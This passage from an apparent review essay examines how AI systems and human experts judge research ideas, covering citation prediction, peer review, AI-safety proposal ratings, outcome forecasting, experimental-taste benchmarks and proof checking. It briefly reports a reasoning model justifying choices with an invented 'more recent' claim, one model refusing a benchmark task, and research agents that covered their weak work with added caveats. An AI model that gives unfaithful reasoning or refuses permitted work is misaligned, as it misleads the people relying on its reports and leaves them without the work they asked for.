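The pitches came from finished papers, so they differ from the untested ideas they stand for. Reviewers at leading management journals often make authors rewrite a paper's theory and sharpen its claimed contribution before it is published. The instructions for writing the pitches preserved the authors' terms and theoretical sophistication, so a model could partly be picking up on polish added during review. Gong and colleagues state that the pitches leave out the methods, but one of their examples mentions a three-wave survey of employees and their partners, which gives information about the quality of the execution as well as the idea.

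The topic of a pitch can also reveal its journal. In psychology, the "strong" tier has only four journals, including one on environmental psychology and one on research methods. The "fair" tier includes journals on happiness and on ageing, and the "limited" tier includes journals on religion and on infancy. A model could learn to match topics to tiers without judging any ideas. Gong and colleagues suggest instead that psychology scored highest because its publishing conventions are the most standardised, but they did not measure this.

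The economics results fit the explanation based on topics. The best model correctly classified 74% and 80% of the pitches from the two lower tiers, which contain many specialised journals, but only 46% of those from the five elite general journals. It usually put the rest one tier too low. Topics are probably less of a problem in management, where more of the journals cover the whole field, so the comparison with experts there is more trustworthy than the psychology score.

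Gong and colleagues reply that if surface clues were enough, the general-purpose models would not have been close to chance. This is not convincing, because a model may need labelled examples to learn which clues go with which tier. Better evidence comes from another test, in which they shortened the pitches to between 40 and 60 words, removing much of the theory and the claims about the contribution. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, still above the experts' vote on the full pitches. But the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so at least one of the models relied heavily on details of the longer text.

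Journals' standards also change. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 judged 46.7% of the new pitches correctly, compared with 58.3% when trained on recent articles. The model trained on older articles rated about 50% too many pitches "exceptional", because competition for space in the top journals had increased. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit journals' known preference for incremental work and established approaches. This would be a serious fault in an evaluator meant to help a system go beyond current science.

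### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In another experiment on management, Gong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to reason before naming a tier. These models were right 40.3% of the time, about 15 points below the weakest fine-tuned model. The researchers argue that scientific taste is tacit, so a model learns it better from examples than by putting reasons into words. GPT-5.5 also did no better with extensive reasoning (31.2%) than without it (32.3%).

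The training reward may have contributed to the gap. A model earned 1 for the exact tier, 0.3 for a neighbouring tier and nothing for any other. If all four tiers are equally likely, guessing a middle tier earns 0.40 on average, while guessing the top or bottom tier earns 0.325. Training therefore encouraged models to choose a middle tier when uncertain, but the test gave credit only for exact answers.

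Tong and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train their judge to reason, and the judge improved. They had about 160 times as many examples, and their judge only had to choose between two papers. They did not compare it with a judge fine-tuned to answer directly. As with the evaluators for fiction, the difference may lie in how the models learned to reason.

### Learning from peer reviews

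Reviews contain more detail than a citation count or a journal's name, and conferences have published hundreds of thousands of them. For *SPARK*, Sanyal, Schapiro and colleagues trained an evaluator called JUDGE on 600,000 reviews from the website OpenReview. They noticed that strong results can raise reviewers' scores whatever the merit of the idea, so they had a language model rewrite the abstracts and reviews without the results. JUDGE writes several critiques of each research idea the SPARK system produces, and a second language model uses them to decide whether to accept the idea. The system has filtered more than 10,000 ideas about AI this way. They report that JUDGE outperformed the models it was built from but give no accuracy figures, so it is hard to know how good the accepted ideas are.

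Individual reviews are noisy labels. A 2010 analysis of 48 studies, cited by Gong and colleagues, found an average kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.17 between reviewers of the same manuscript. Training on many reviews averages out individual errors but not shared ones, which may be large. In *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025), human reviewers' scores correlated at −0.09 with measures of a paper's later influence. An untrained language model's scores did worse, at −0.21, although the model could match human experts at spotting papers that would become the 1% most cited in their field.

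Language models also seem to be better at checking papers than at recognising important ideas. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) found that a model's correctness scores for finance and accounting papers helped predict which ones leading journals would publish, but its scores for originality and significance did not. In *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (2026), fine-tuned models could tell articles that experts had recommended from others, but they struggled to distinguish very good articles from good ones. Such an evaluator could remove most of a generator's poor proposals but would help little in choosing the best of the rest.

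## Science: researchers judging proposals written by AI

Citations and journal decisions mostly concern finished papers by people. A system that proposes its own research needs feedback on untested ideas, and the most direct source is experienced researchers who read the proposals. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran the first large comparison of human and machine ideas. They paid 49 language technology researchers to write one idea each. A group of 79 researchers, including 24 of the writers, reviewed both kinds of ideas without knowing which were which.

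All the ideas proposed new ways of prompting language models and followed the same template. A language model then rewrote them in a uniform style. In a small test afterwards, experts correctly judged whether an idea came from the machine or a human only half the time, which is no better than guessing.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote 4,000 ideas for each of seven topics, but only about 200 per topic were distinct. The model then compared the distinct ideas in pairs over five rounds, and its top choices went to the reviewers. One of the researchers also chose a set by hand from the same pool. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

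| Ideas | Novelty | Feasibility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by researchers | 4.84 | 6.61 | 4.68 |
| Written and chosen by the model | 5.64 | 6.34 | 4.85 |
| Written by the model, chosen by a researcher | 5.81 | 6.44 | 5.34 |

Reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human ideas, and the difference was statistically significant. The ideas the model had chosen also scored slightly higher overall, but that difference could be due to chance. The human ideas were not the writers' best, since most writers thought of theirs on the spot and, on average, placed it only in the top 43% of their past ideas.

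The reviewers' overall scores correlated at 0.73 with novelty but only 0.10 with feasibility, so an idea could do well even if reviewers doubted it was feasible. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) found that when researchers later carried out AI and human ideas, the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

Ideas chosen by hand scored 0.49 higher overall than those the model chose. That difference is only about twice the standard error, but it fits other evidence that the model was a poor judge of these ideas. The model had picked the accepted paper over the rejected one in 71% of pairs of conference papers rewritten as proposals, but its accuracy was 53% when it had to separate the best-rated quarter of the study's ideas from the worst-rated quarter.

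The reviewers were not much more consistent. When Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups, one group's scores predicted which ideas the other group placed in its top and bottom quarters with 56% accuracy. The same measure gives 66% and 72% for two machine-learning conferences, where reviewers can see results. Averaging more than 100 reviews can still show that one group of ideas seems more novel than another, but two or three reviews are weak evidence of which single idea is best.

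### Getting researchers to agree

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) looked for ways to make such judgements more reliable in AI safety research, which studies how to prevent harm from AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each of 45 questions, such as why defences against malicious instructions do well in tests but fail in real use. Several rounds of selection reduced these to three per question, or 135 in total.

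Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals. Four researchers judged the proposals for each question, giving each proposal a score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (comparable to the work of a full-time safety researcher) and stating how confident they were. The four then discussed their disagreements in pairs, and each researcher revised their own scores.

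Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, so two partners who merely persuaded each other would not raise the measured agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

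Discussion alone did not raise agreement, and keeping only the confident judgements raised it a little. Doing both raised it from 53% to 68%. Averaging the partners' original scores gave only 57%, so discussion seems to have added something that averaging does not.

The evidence for this is thin, though. The 68% comes from 58 comparisons, and 30 of them were made by one researcher, whose agreement with others rose only from 59% to 62%. The other six researchers who reported strong confidence contributed between two and eight comparisons each. Agreement rose for all six, but the increase from 59% to 68% among confident judgements could still be due to chance.

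The recorded discussions suggest that talking can resolve some disagreements between researchers but not others. A language model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one did not know about earlier work, and in 6% the text had confused both. A conversation can clear up all of these. In another 23%, the researchers made different predictions about, for example, whether a technique would work, and an experiment would settle these better than an argument. In 21%, they weighted importance, novelty and ease of execution differently, so they could understand the proposals equally well and still prefer different ones.

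Agreement was also higher when a researcher's scores for two proposals differed by at least two points. Among confident judgements after discussion, counting only these pairs raised agreement from 68% to 83% for proposals answering the same question, although only 18 comparisons remained. For proposals answering different questions, agreement rose from 64% to 79%. Part of the increase, as with other sets of clear-cut pairs, is because these pairs are easier to judge.

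Review time may matter too, but nobody has varied it on its own. The safety researchers spent about six minutes alone with each proposal and four discussing it, while reviewers in the 2024 study took 32 minutes per review. Agreement before any filtering was low in both studies, at 53% and 56%, although they measured it differently.

In a separate trial, researchers compared longer proposals by people and by the AI system, without discussing them or rating their own confidence. They preferred the AI system's proposals about half the time. But they also agreed with one another only about half the time, so the result does not show that the proposals were equally good. Baig and colleagues concluded that the researchers had needed more time and a discussion.

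### What 92 pairs can show about the models

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had judged with strong confidence after discussion and scored at least two points apart. They used each proposal at most ten times, which left 92 pairs. Most pairs combine proposals for different questions, so often no other researcher had scored both. The team therefore compared scores from the other discussion pair, picking one of its two researchers at random for each proposal. These comparisons matched the original preference 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

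The best of 19 language models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. Kimi K3 reached 59%, Claude Opus 5 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the ranking of the models is very uncertain.

Fable 5's lead over chance is also weak evidence by itself, because if 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best of them would score about 60% on average. Its improvement with longer reasoning is better evidence. It went from 48% at the lowest reasoning setting to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both tests.

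The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is harder to attribute to chance, but the researchers had discussed the proposals first, while each model answered alone. Four proposals also appear ten times each. On the 52 pairs without them, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, too small a difference to rule out chance with so few pairs. One researcher supplied about 40% of the labels, so the test partly measures how well a model predicts that person's preferences.

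Fable 5 did much better on the 74 pairs from different questions (69%) than on the 18 pairs from the same question (31%). The instructions were to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, because every proposal answered its question well enough. But in same-question pairs, 42% of the models' explanations still relied mainly on this, compared with 5% in the other pairs. When the researchers hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on same-question pairs.

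With only 18 pairs, each one changes the result by almost six percentage points, so the 31% might be bad luck. But these are the pairs that matter for best-of-n selection, so the 69% is poor evidence that Fable 5 could select the best of its own proposals.

The models could identify some of what the researchers valued but gave it little weight in their own preferences. When asked which proposal in a pair was more novel, five leading models gave answers that correlated with the researchers' preferences at between 0.36 and 0.51. Those answers were almost unrelated to which proposals the models themselves preferred. The models' preferences instead followed their judgments of importance, which hardly predicted what the researchers preferred.

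Training on researchers' choices might correct this, but Baig and colleagues did not train any of the models. When they gave the models examples of the researchers' scores and comments, Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66% and Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models often inferred crude patterns from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. TASTE therefore measures how well general-purpose models judge safety proposals, but not how well a model trained on researchers' choices could judge them.

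People can also choose badly among AI-written proposals. In December 2025, the team entered what it considered the best two of 40 such proposals in a real selection round for a research fellowship. The fellowship's selectors did not know that a model had written them. One came 37th out of 74, and the other came last.

### Whether unusual proposals are worse

Zhong and colleagues gave six AI models the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research, then compared the models' proposals with 11,566 human papers from 2026. Another language model judged whether two documents shared a problem, a motivation, an approach or a research plan. Human papers often have no match either, so the researchers took as their baseline how often the 2026 papers matched one another.

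In the design of efficient machine-learning systems, 28% of the human papers shared a problem with another human paper and 4% shared an approach. Sets of 300 proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the problems of 1.0% to 1.8% of the papers and the approaches of at most 0.2%. In automated research, one set from the same model covered nearly all the tasks and methods that researchers worked with, but only about half of the ways they combined them.

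A typical difference appears in work on language models too large for fast memory, whose parts have to be loaded repeatedly. In a human-written paper, researchers retrained the component that decides which parts to use, so that it would reuse recent ones. An AI proposal for the same problem was to leave the model unchanged and try to predict which parts it would need.

Llama 4 Scout, an older model, stayed at roughly a third of the human level on both problems and approaches, whereas some other models fell further behind on approaches. Human papers also share approaches less often than problems, because approaches are more specific, and this accounts for most of Llama's drop from problems to approaches.

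Llama also shows why matching is a poor measure of quality. It matched the most human ideas of the six models, but expert reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had among the fewest matches and the highest rating, 46.9, close to the 49.5 for human papers. Zhong and colleagues state that a low match does not by itself imply low quality.

Eleven reviewers assessed 192 documents without being told their source. The aim was to find out whether unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities. Half of the documents were proposals, half of which had a matching paper, and the rest were 2026 papers, half of which had a matching proposal. The table gives average scores out of 100.

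| | Overall | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers with an AI counterpart | 50.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Human papers without one | 49.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 |
| AI proposals with a human counterpart | 39.2 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| AI proposals without one | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |

Reviewers rated human papers without a counterpart no lower than those with one. AI proposals without a counterpart scored about 8 points lower on expected success than those with one, but only about 1 point lower overall. Departing from what the community does is therefore a mild warning sign in a model's proposal, but not a fault in itself. An evaluator that penalised every departure would also reject human work that reviewers rated as highly as work with a counterpart.

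The reviewers identified 86% of the AI proposals as machine-written, so prejudice against AI may explain part of the proposals' lower scores. It does not explain the difference between matched and unmatched proposals, because reviewers identified both kinds equally often. The papers had another advantage, since their authors had already done the work and decided it was worth publishing.

### Spotting unsound proposals

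A system might leave the choice of the best proposals to people and only discard those whose experiments could not test their hypothesis. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can identify such proposals. They took papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference and had a model extract each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results. They labeled the proposals using the conference reviewers' soundness scores. After they dropped papers with middling scores or much disagreement among reviewers, 641 sound and 458 unsound proposals remained.

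With ordinary instructions, 12 models approved 92% of the sound proposals on average, but also 74% of the unsound ones. When the researchers told the models to reject anything not clearly strong, the average approval rate fell to 20% for unsound proposals and 36% for sound ones. GPT-5.4, which had been among the better judges, now rejected every proposal.

The benefit to a generator depends on how many of its proposals are sound before selection. If half are sound, 55% of those selected under the ordinary instructions are sound, compared with 65% under the strict ones. If only one in ten is sound, the figures are 12% and 17%, and selection under the strict instructions also discards almost two-thirds of the sound proposals.

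Unlike the models, the conference reviewers had seen the results. To make the comparison fairer, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models still approved 65% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound.

Going by the published percentages, with the conference labels as the standard, the experts approved 17 of the 208 unsound proposals (8%) and 69 of the 119 sound ones (58%). With ordinary instructions, GPT-5.4 approved a similar share of the sound proposals (56%) but 27% of the unsound ones. On this evidence, the experts were better judges than the models, although only one expert read each proposal and none of the models had been trained for the task.

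The models could recognise crude faults, though the faults in real submissions are usually harder to see. When the researchers altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments plainly did not fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

### Learning from a few expensive comparisons

Judgements as careful as those in TASTE take too much expert time to collect in bulk. Four researchers each spent about half an hour on each of 45 questions, including the discussion, for a total of about 90 hours. This produced 92 pairs, or about one per hour of expert time. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, evaluators trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Collecting that many at the same rate would take about 2,000 hours.

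One way to need fewer comparisons is to start from an evaluator that already knows what researchers generally like. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, did this for quantum computing. Their system scores each proposal on six qualities, including novelty, generality and depth, and predicts a choice between two proposals from

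preference for A = w₁ × d₁ + w₂ × d₂ + … + w₆ × d₆ + adjustments

where each d is A's score minus B's on one quality, each w is the weight given to that quality, and the adjustments come from rules for particular kinds of proposal. The system prefers A if the total is positive. The starting weights and rules came from the verdicts of several language models that had seen later evidence, such as follow-up work and citations. The system then adapted them to one researcher using 15 of that person's comparisons.

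Seven researchers took part, and each made ten further comparisons to test the system. A prediction counts as correct only if it is right in both orders of the two proposals, and choices the researcher was sure of get more weight. The system scored 0.69, while a language model that simply read the same 15 comparisons scored 0.48.

Very little of that advantage came from the personal feedback. The starting weights and rules scored 0.68 before the system saw any of a researcher's choices, and a difference of 0.01 on 70 test comparisons is about one comparison. Personal feedback helped more in a version with a smaller language model and a weaker starting point, where the score rose from 0.54 to 0.61.

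Fan and colleagues also tried the system with 20 researchers in quantum research, computer science, statistics and medicine, who used it to look for research directions. When the system and the simpler method ranked different proposals higher, the researchers engaged more with the system's pick in 68% of cases, excluding ties. Engagement meant opening, refining or adopting a proposal. But the comparison does not separate the effect of personal feedback from the effect of the better starting point.

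Researchers' preferences differed even where the system gained little from those differences. Two of the quantum researchers made opposite choices on some of the same pairs, so an evaluator with one fixed ranking must mispredict one of them on each of those pairs. A tool that suggests projects to a particular scientist should learn the two researchers' tastes separately, though this would not show which proposal in a pair would produce the better result.

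## Choosing by results: experiments, tests and proofs

To find out which of two proposals gives the better result, somebody has to carry them out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si and colleagues had researchers carry out ideas for prompting language models. Reviewers had already scored these ideas as proposals. The researchers chose topics they knew, and each received one idea at random, without learning whether a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written it. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and they could change details such as the dataset but not the method. Of the 66 who started, 43 finished, working 103 hours on average. Only one of the other 23 dropped out because of the idea.

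Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, scored the 19 projects based on human ideas and the 24 based on AI ideas. The table gives the average scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, before and after the researchers carried out the ideas.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
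| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores, but there were so few projects that this difference could be due to chance.

Chance in which ideas were sampled explains little of the fall. Before anyone carried them out, these 24 AI ideas had an average overall score of 5.38, compared with 4.85 for all the ideas the model had chosen and 5.34 for all those chosen by hand. Even if all 24 came from the lower-scoring set, an unusually high-scoring sample would account for only about half a point of the two-point fall.

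The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. Reviewers of proposals often assumed the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers of finished projects could see whether the method had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and high running costs that the proposal reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

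Some AI ideas also required more work than a researcher could do in three months. Six included human evaluation of the output, and one of these had been praised for its plan to recruit native speakers of several languages. The researchers used automatic evaluation instead to save time and money. But when Si and colleagues left out those six ideas, the scores of the remaining AI ideas still fell much further than those of the human ideas.

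An idea's score as a proposal mostly only weakly predicted its score as a project, and the AI ideas that reviewers had found most exciting tended to become less exciting projects. Noise in the reviews would weaken the link between the scores, but it would not lower one group's average by two points. The reviewers shared the error of expecting too much of the AI ideas, and an evaluator trained on their ratings would learn it too.

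### Training on measured results

Nobody can test thousands of proposals this way at 103 hours each, but an evaluator can learn from the measured results of experiments that researchers have already run. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods that conference papers had compared directly. The method that won on more benchmarks (standard tests) counted as the better one. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and added a search tool that finds and summarises earlier papers. They then tested the system on 1,585 other pairs, each with at least one method published after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

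The trained system chose correctly in 77% of the pairs. With the same search tool but no fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, and other leading models of the time did about as well. These scores are better than random guessing, although Wen and colleagues describe them as no better. As in the tests of Scientific Judge, a model had to choose correctly with each pair shown in both orders, so guessing would score about 25%. If each order were counted separately, GPT-4.1's accuracy would be between 52% and 76%, and the trained system's between 77% and 89%. Training therefore improved the model's choices, but the scores do not show by how much.

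Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts in language technology, who had published an average of 19 papers each. Panels of five judged 45 of the pairs, and each expert spent about nine minutes on a pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), which is no better than chance. The trained system was right on 29 (64.4%), even though it had to be right in both orders and the experts answered only once. Counting only the most accurate expert on each topic gives 27 (60.0%), but this overstates those experts' accuracy because the researchers identified them from their answers to the same pairs. In such a small test, the system's seven-pair lead over the majority could be luck.

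A paper's new method usually beats the older ones it is compared with, so a system could score well just by picking the newer method. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was about the same when the older method won. They also had a language model suggest other features the system might rely on, such as mathematical complexity, and tested 289 of them. On average, accuracy was 81% when the feature was more prominent in the winning method and 69% when it was not. The system probably relies somewhat on such features, but they don't account for most of its success.

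Wen and colleagues then tested the system on 35 unpublished ideas, about half from people and half from AI. Other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea, apparently in the execution study. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with the existing method it was compared against in its experiments. One of the two did better in 33 pairs, and the system predicted the winner in 21 of them (63.6%).

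This result is hard to interpret, because the margin of error is about 16 percentage points and the researchers do not report how often the new idea won. If the new idea lost in 60% of the pairs, for example, always picking the existing method would have scored 60%. The test also doesn't show whether the system could choose the best of several new ideas, because it only measured whether the system could tell that a new idea improves on an existing method.

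A much smaller model can learn the same task. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses 11,488 pairs of methods from leaderboards, which rank methods by their benchmark scores. After fine-tuning, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 and 25% for guessing under the same two-order rule. The best version trained to reason before choosing scored 73%. One of the reasoning versions stopped producing reasoning partway through training, and another sometimes justified its choice by calling an idea more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

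The fine-tuned model was much weaker outside language technology. On recent leaderboards from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, it scored 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5. The papers in the main test were from the same years as those in the training set, so some may have been in the underlying model's pretraining data. But before fine-tuning, that model scored no better than guessing, so it could not have been using much of what it had memorized.

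### Predicting the size of an improvement

A system with many ideas and limited computing time also needs to know how much each idea is likely to help. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning contests. Five models then saw each program, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score.

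The best of the five models, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction for 82% of the 269 ideas that the researchers could analyse. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, so they accounted for about half of the variation in the results. The square root of R², 0.70, is the correlation r in the selection formula. Opus 5.5 did not learn to make these predictions from anyone's ratings of the ideas. All five models underestimated large changes, but this does little harm to selection, which depends more on the order of the ideas than on the exact sizes of the changes. The researchers found no sign that models favoured their own ideas.

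The correlation would probably be lower in ordinary use. To get a range of results, Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to make the score worse. A system improving its own work would try only changes meant to help, which are harder to tell apart. The best model's R² also varied by task and was 0.94 for detecting toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

Imperfect predictions are still useful for deciding which experiments to run. If a model's predictions correlate with results at r = 0.70 and there are 100 ideas, taking the top-ranked idea without any experiments gains about 1.8σ. Testing ten random ideas and keeping the best gains 1.5σ. Testing the model's ten top-ranked ideas and keeping the best gains about 2.4σ, nearly as much as the 2.5σ from testing all 100. The experiments correct most of the model's mistakes within the shortlist.

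### Measuring taste by the computing time it saves

Researchers usually run an experiment, interpret it and then choose the next one, rather than choosing once from a fixed list. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models do this in AI research. Its eight tasks include choosing training data for a language model and predicting human preferences. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent writes and runs the code, so differences in programming skill should matter little. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

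The researchers recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each task under the same conditions, with the same agent writing their code, and the best attempt became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn define experimental taste by

multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed

where both times are for reaching the same score, namely the final score of whichever did worse. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2.

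Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) on seven tasks, and refused one other. The interval is wide because a model's multiplier can vary greatly between tasks, but it excludes 1, the level of the best experts. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and an expert's cost $9,123, including salary. On these tasks, a model outperformed experienced researchers by a measure that does not depend on anyone's opinion of its ideas.

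Good experimental taste in this sense differs from agreeing with researchers about proposals. Claude Opus 5 matched safety researchers' preferences in only 51% of the TASTE pairs, but on four of the TasteVal tasks it was about as efficient as the best experts, with a multiplier of 1.12. The comparison is loose because the tests cover different kinds of research. A model also gets many chances to find out that it was wrong in TasteVal, whereas in TASTE it judges written proposals.

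The experts were better at deciding whether an improvement was real. The strongest ones first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

### New methods and open-ended questions

Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted. Most adjusted an existing method or combined several, and a few changed part of a method. None introduced a component that was new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. The experts introduced no new components either; 20% of their solutions adjusted a known method, 72% combined known methods and 8% changed part of one. TasteVal therefore shows that models can search efficiently among known methods and their combinations,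 but gives no evidence that they can invent new methods.

Open-ended research also requires judging which directions are worth pursuing. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing. The papers' authors rejected the agents' work on both questions. The agents had proposed directions that these reviewers found impressive, but dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day, and later kept working on unpromising directions and responded to criticism by adding caveats.

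The agents had good ideas and discarded them. An experiment can help a system choose only if it tests the idea fairly, and someone has to judge whether it does. There were only two cases, though. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches.

### Selection with an automatic score

When a computer can score ideas quickly and reliably, a system can run the whole cycle of generating and selecting them without a human judge. AlphaEvolve, introduced by Google DeepMind in 2025, does this for computer programs. A language model rewrites part of a program, an automatic test runs and scores the new version, and the system keeps the best versions as starting points for later rounds. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than repeated use of Volker Strassen's 1969 method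 requires. A computer can score such a method without relying on human taste, by counting the multiplications and checking that the answers are right.

Anthropic has since used a similar loop on AI training itself, according to The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds*. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in another model, one at a time. An agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model with it for about 30 minutes and measured the result on a benchmark. Over several rounds, it kept the methods that worked best.

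The agents improved the model on all ten benchmarks without making it worse overall. On average, their best method beat experienced human researchers' proposals within six hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while Anthropic pays its researchers $150 an hour. Each idea took half an hour to test, compared with about 100 hours in the execution study, so the agents could test many ideas that failed.

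### What a proof checker can confirm

Mathematics has an even more reliable test. A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already accepted. It therefore rejects a proof with a hidden gap, even one that convinces human readers. A mathematician or an AI system first has to write the theorem and its proof in the checker's formal language.

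This removes the over-optimisation that limits best-of-n with a learned evaluator. If each attempt at a proof succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 1,000 attempts and over 99% after 5,000. The checker rejects failures, so more attempts cannot make the result worse. In practice, the chance rises more slowly because attempts by one model often fail for the same reason.

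AI systems now solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, after an 88-hour effort by thousands of agents. Earlier that year, AI solved a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed about eight decades before. According to The Washington Post (2026), Erdős had proposed an answer and eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof. These results are better in the strictest sense, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on what people think of it.

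But people had chosen both problems. Navier–Stokes was one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize, and Erdős's question had been on mathematicians' lists for decades. Who came up with the approach to Navier–Stokes is also in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related equations with Levent Alpoge of Anthropic, accused OpenAI of copying the unusual approach that the two had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having had access to their work.

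A proof checker doesn't help a system choose problems, because it accepts any correct proof, whether the theorem is dull or deep. A system rewarded only for correct proofs could produce millions of true statements that nobody wants. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a theorem that was straightforward to prove. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding the definitions that made it easy to state. A system that is given a finished statement to prove doesn't do this work.

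### Solving as a proxy for understanding

Three days after OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to this use of famous problems. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), accepts that AI can now solve major open problems, but calls solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and argues that the companies' push to solve them is harming mathematics.

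The fuller text in Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI* explains that solving a famous problem used to be a clear sign that someone had found new ideas and methods, which other mathematicians then studied and discussed at length. Solving such problems therefore worked as a proxy for progress in understanding. It no longer does if a machine can reach the answer by a route that teaches people little.

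This argument parallels the worry about polished prose in machine-written stories. When people solved the problems, solutions came with insight, but a system optimised for solutions may produce them without it. A proof checker cannot detect the missing insight because it tests only correctness.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the standard of understanding has changed. Mathematicians came to accept computer-assisted proofs, and no individual can fully absorb the thousands of pages in the classification of finite simple groups. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way.

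Nguyen is right that a proof can come first and understanding later. But the people who produced the classification could explain their parts of it, and mathematicians may not have time to interpret AI proofs if machines produce hundreds of them. Researchers could test the medallists' claim by comparing how often mathematicians reuse ideas from AI proofs and from human proofs of similar theorems.

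### Deciding what to aim for

People set the goal and the measure even when they don't judge the candidates themselves. People chose the benchmarks that Anthropic's agents worked towards, and according to the paper about them, the method is useful only if those benchmarks reflect what researchers want. In formal mathematics, someone must also check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because the proof checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement too.

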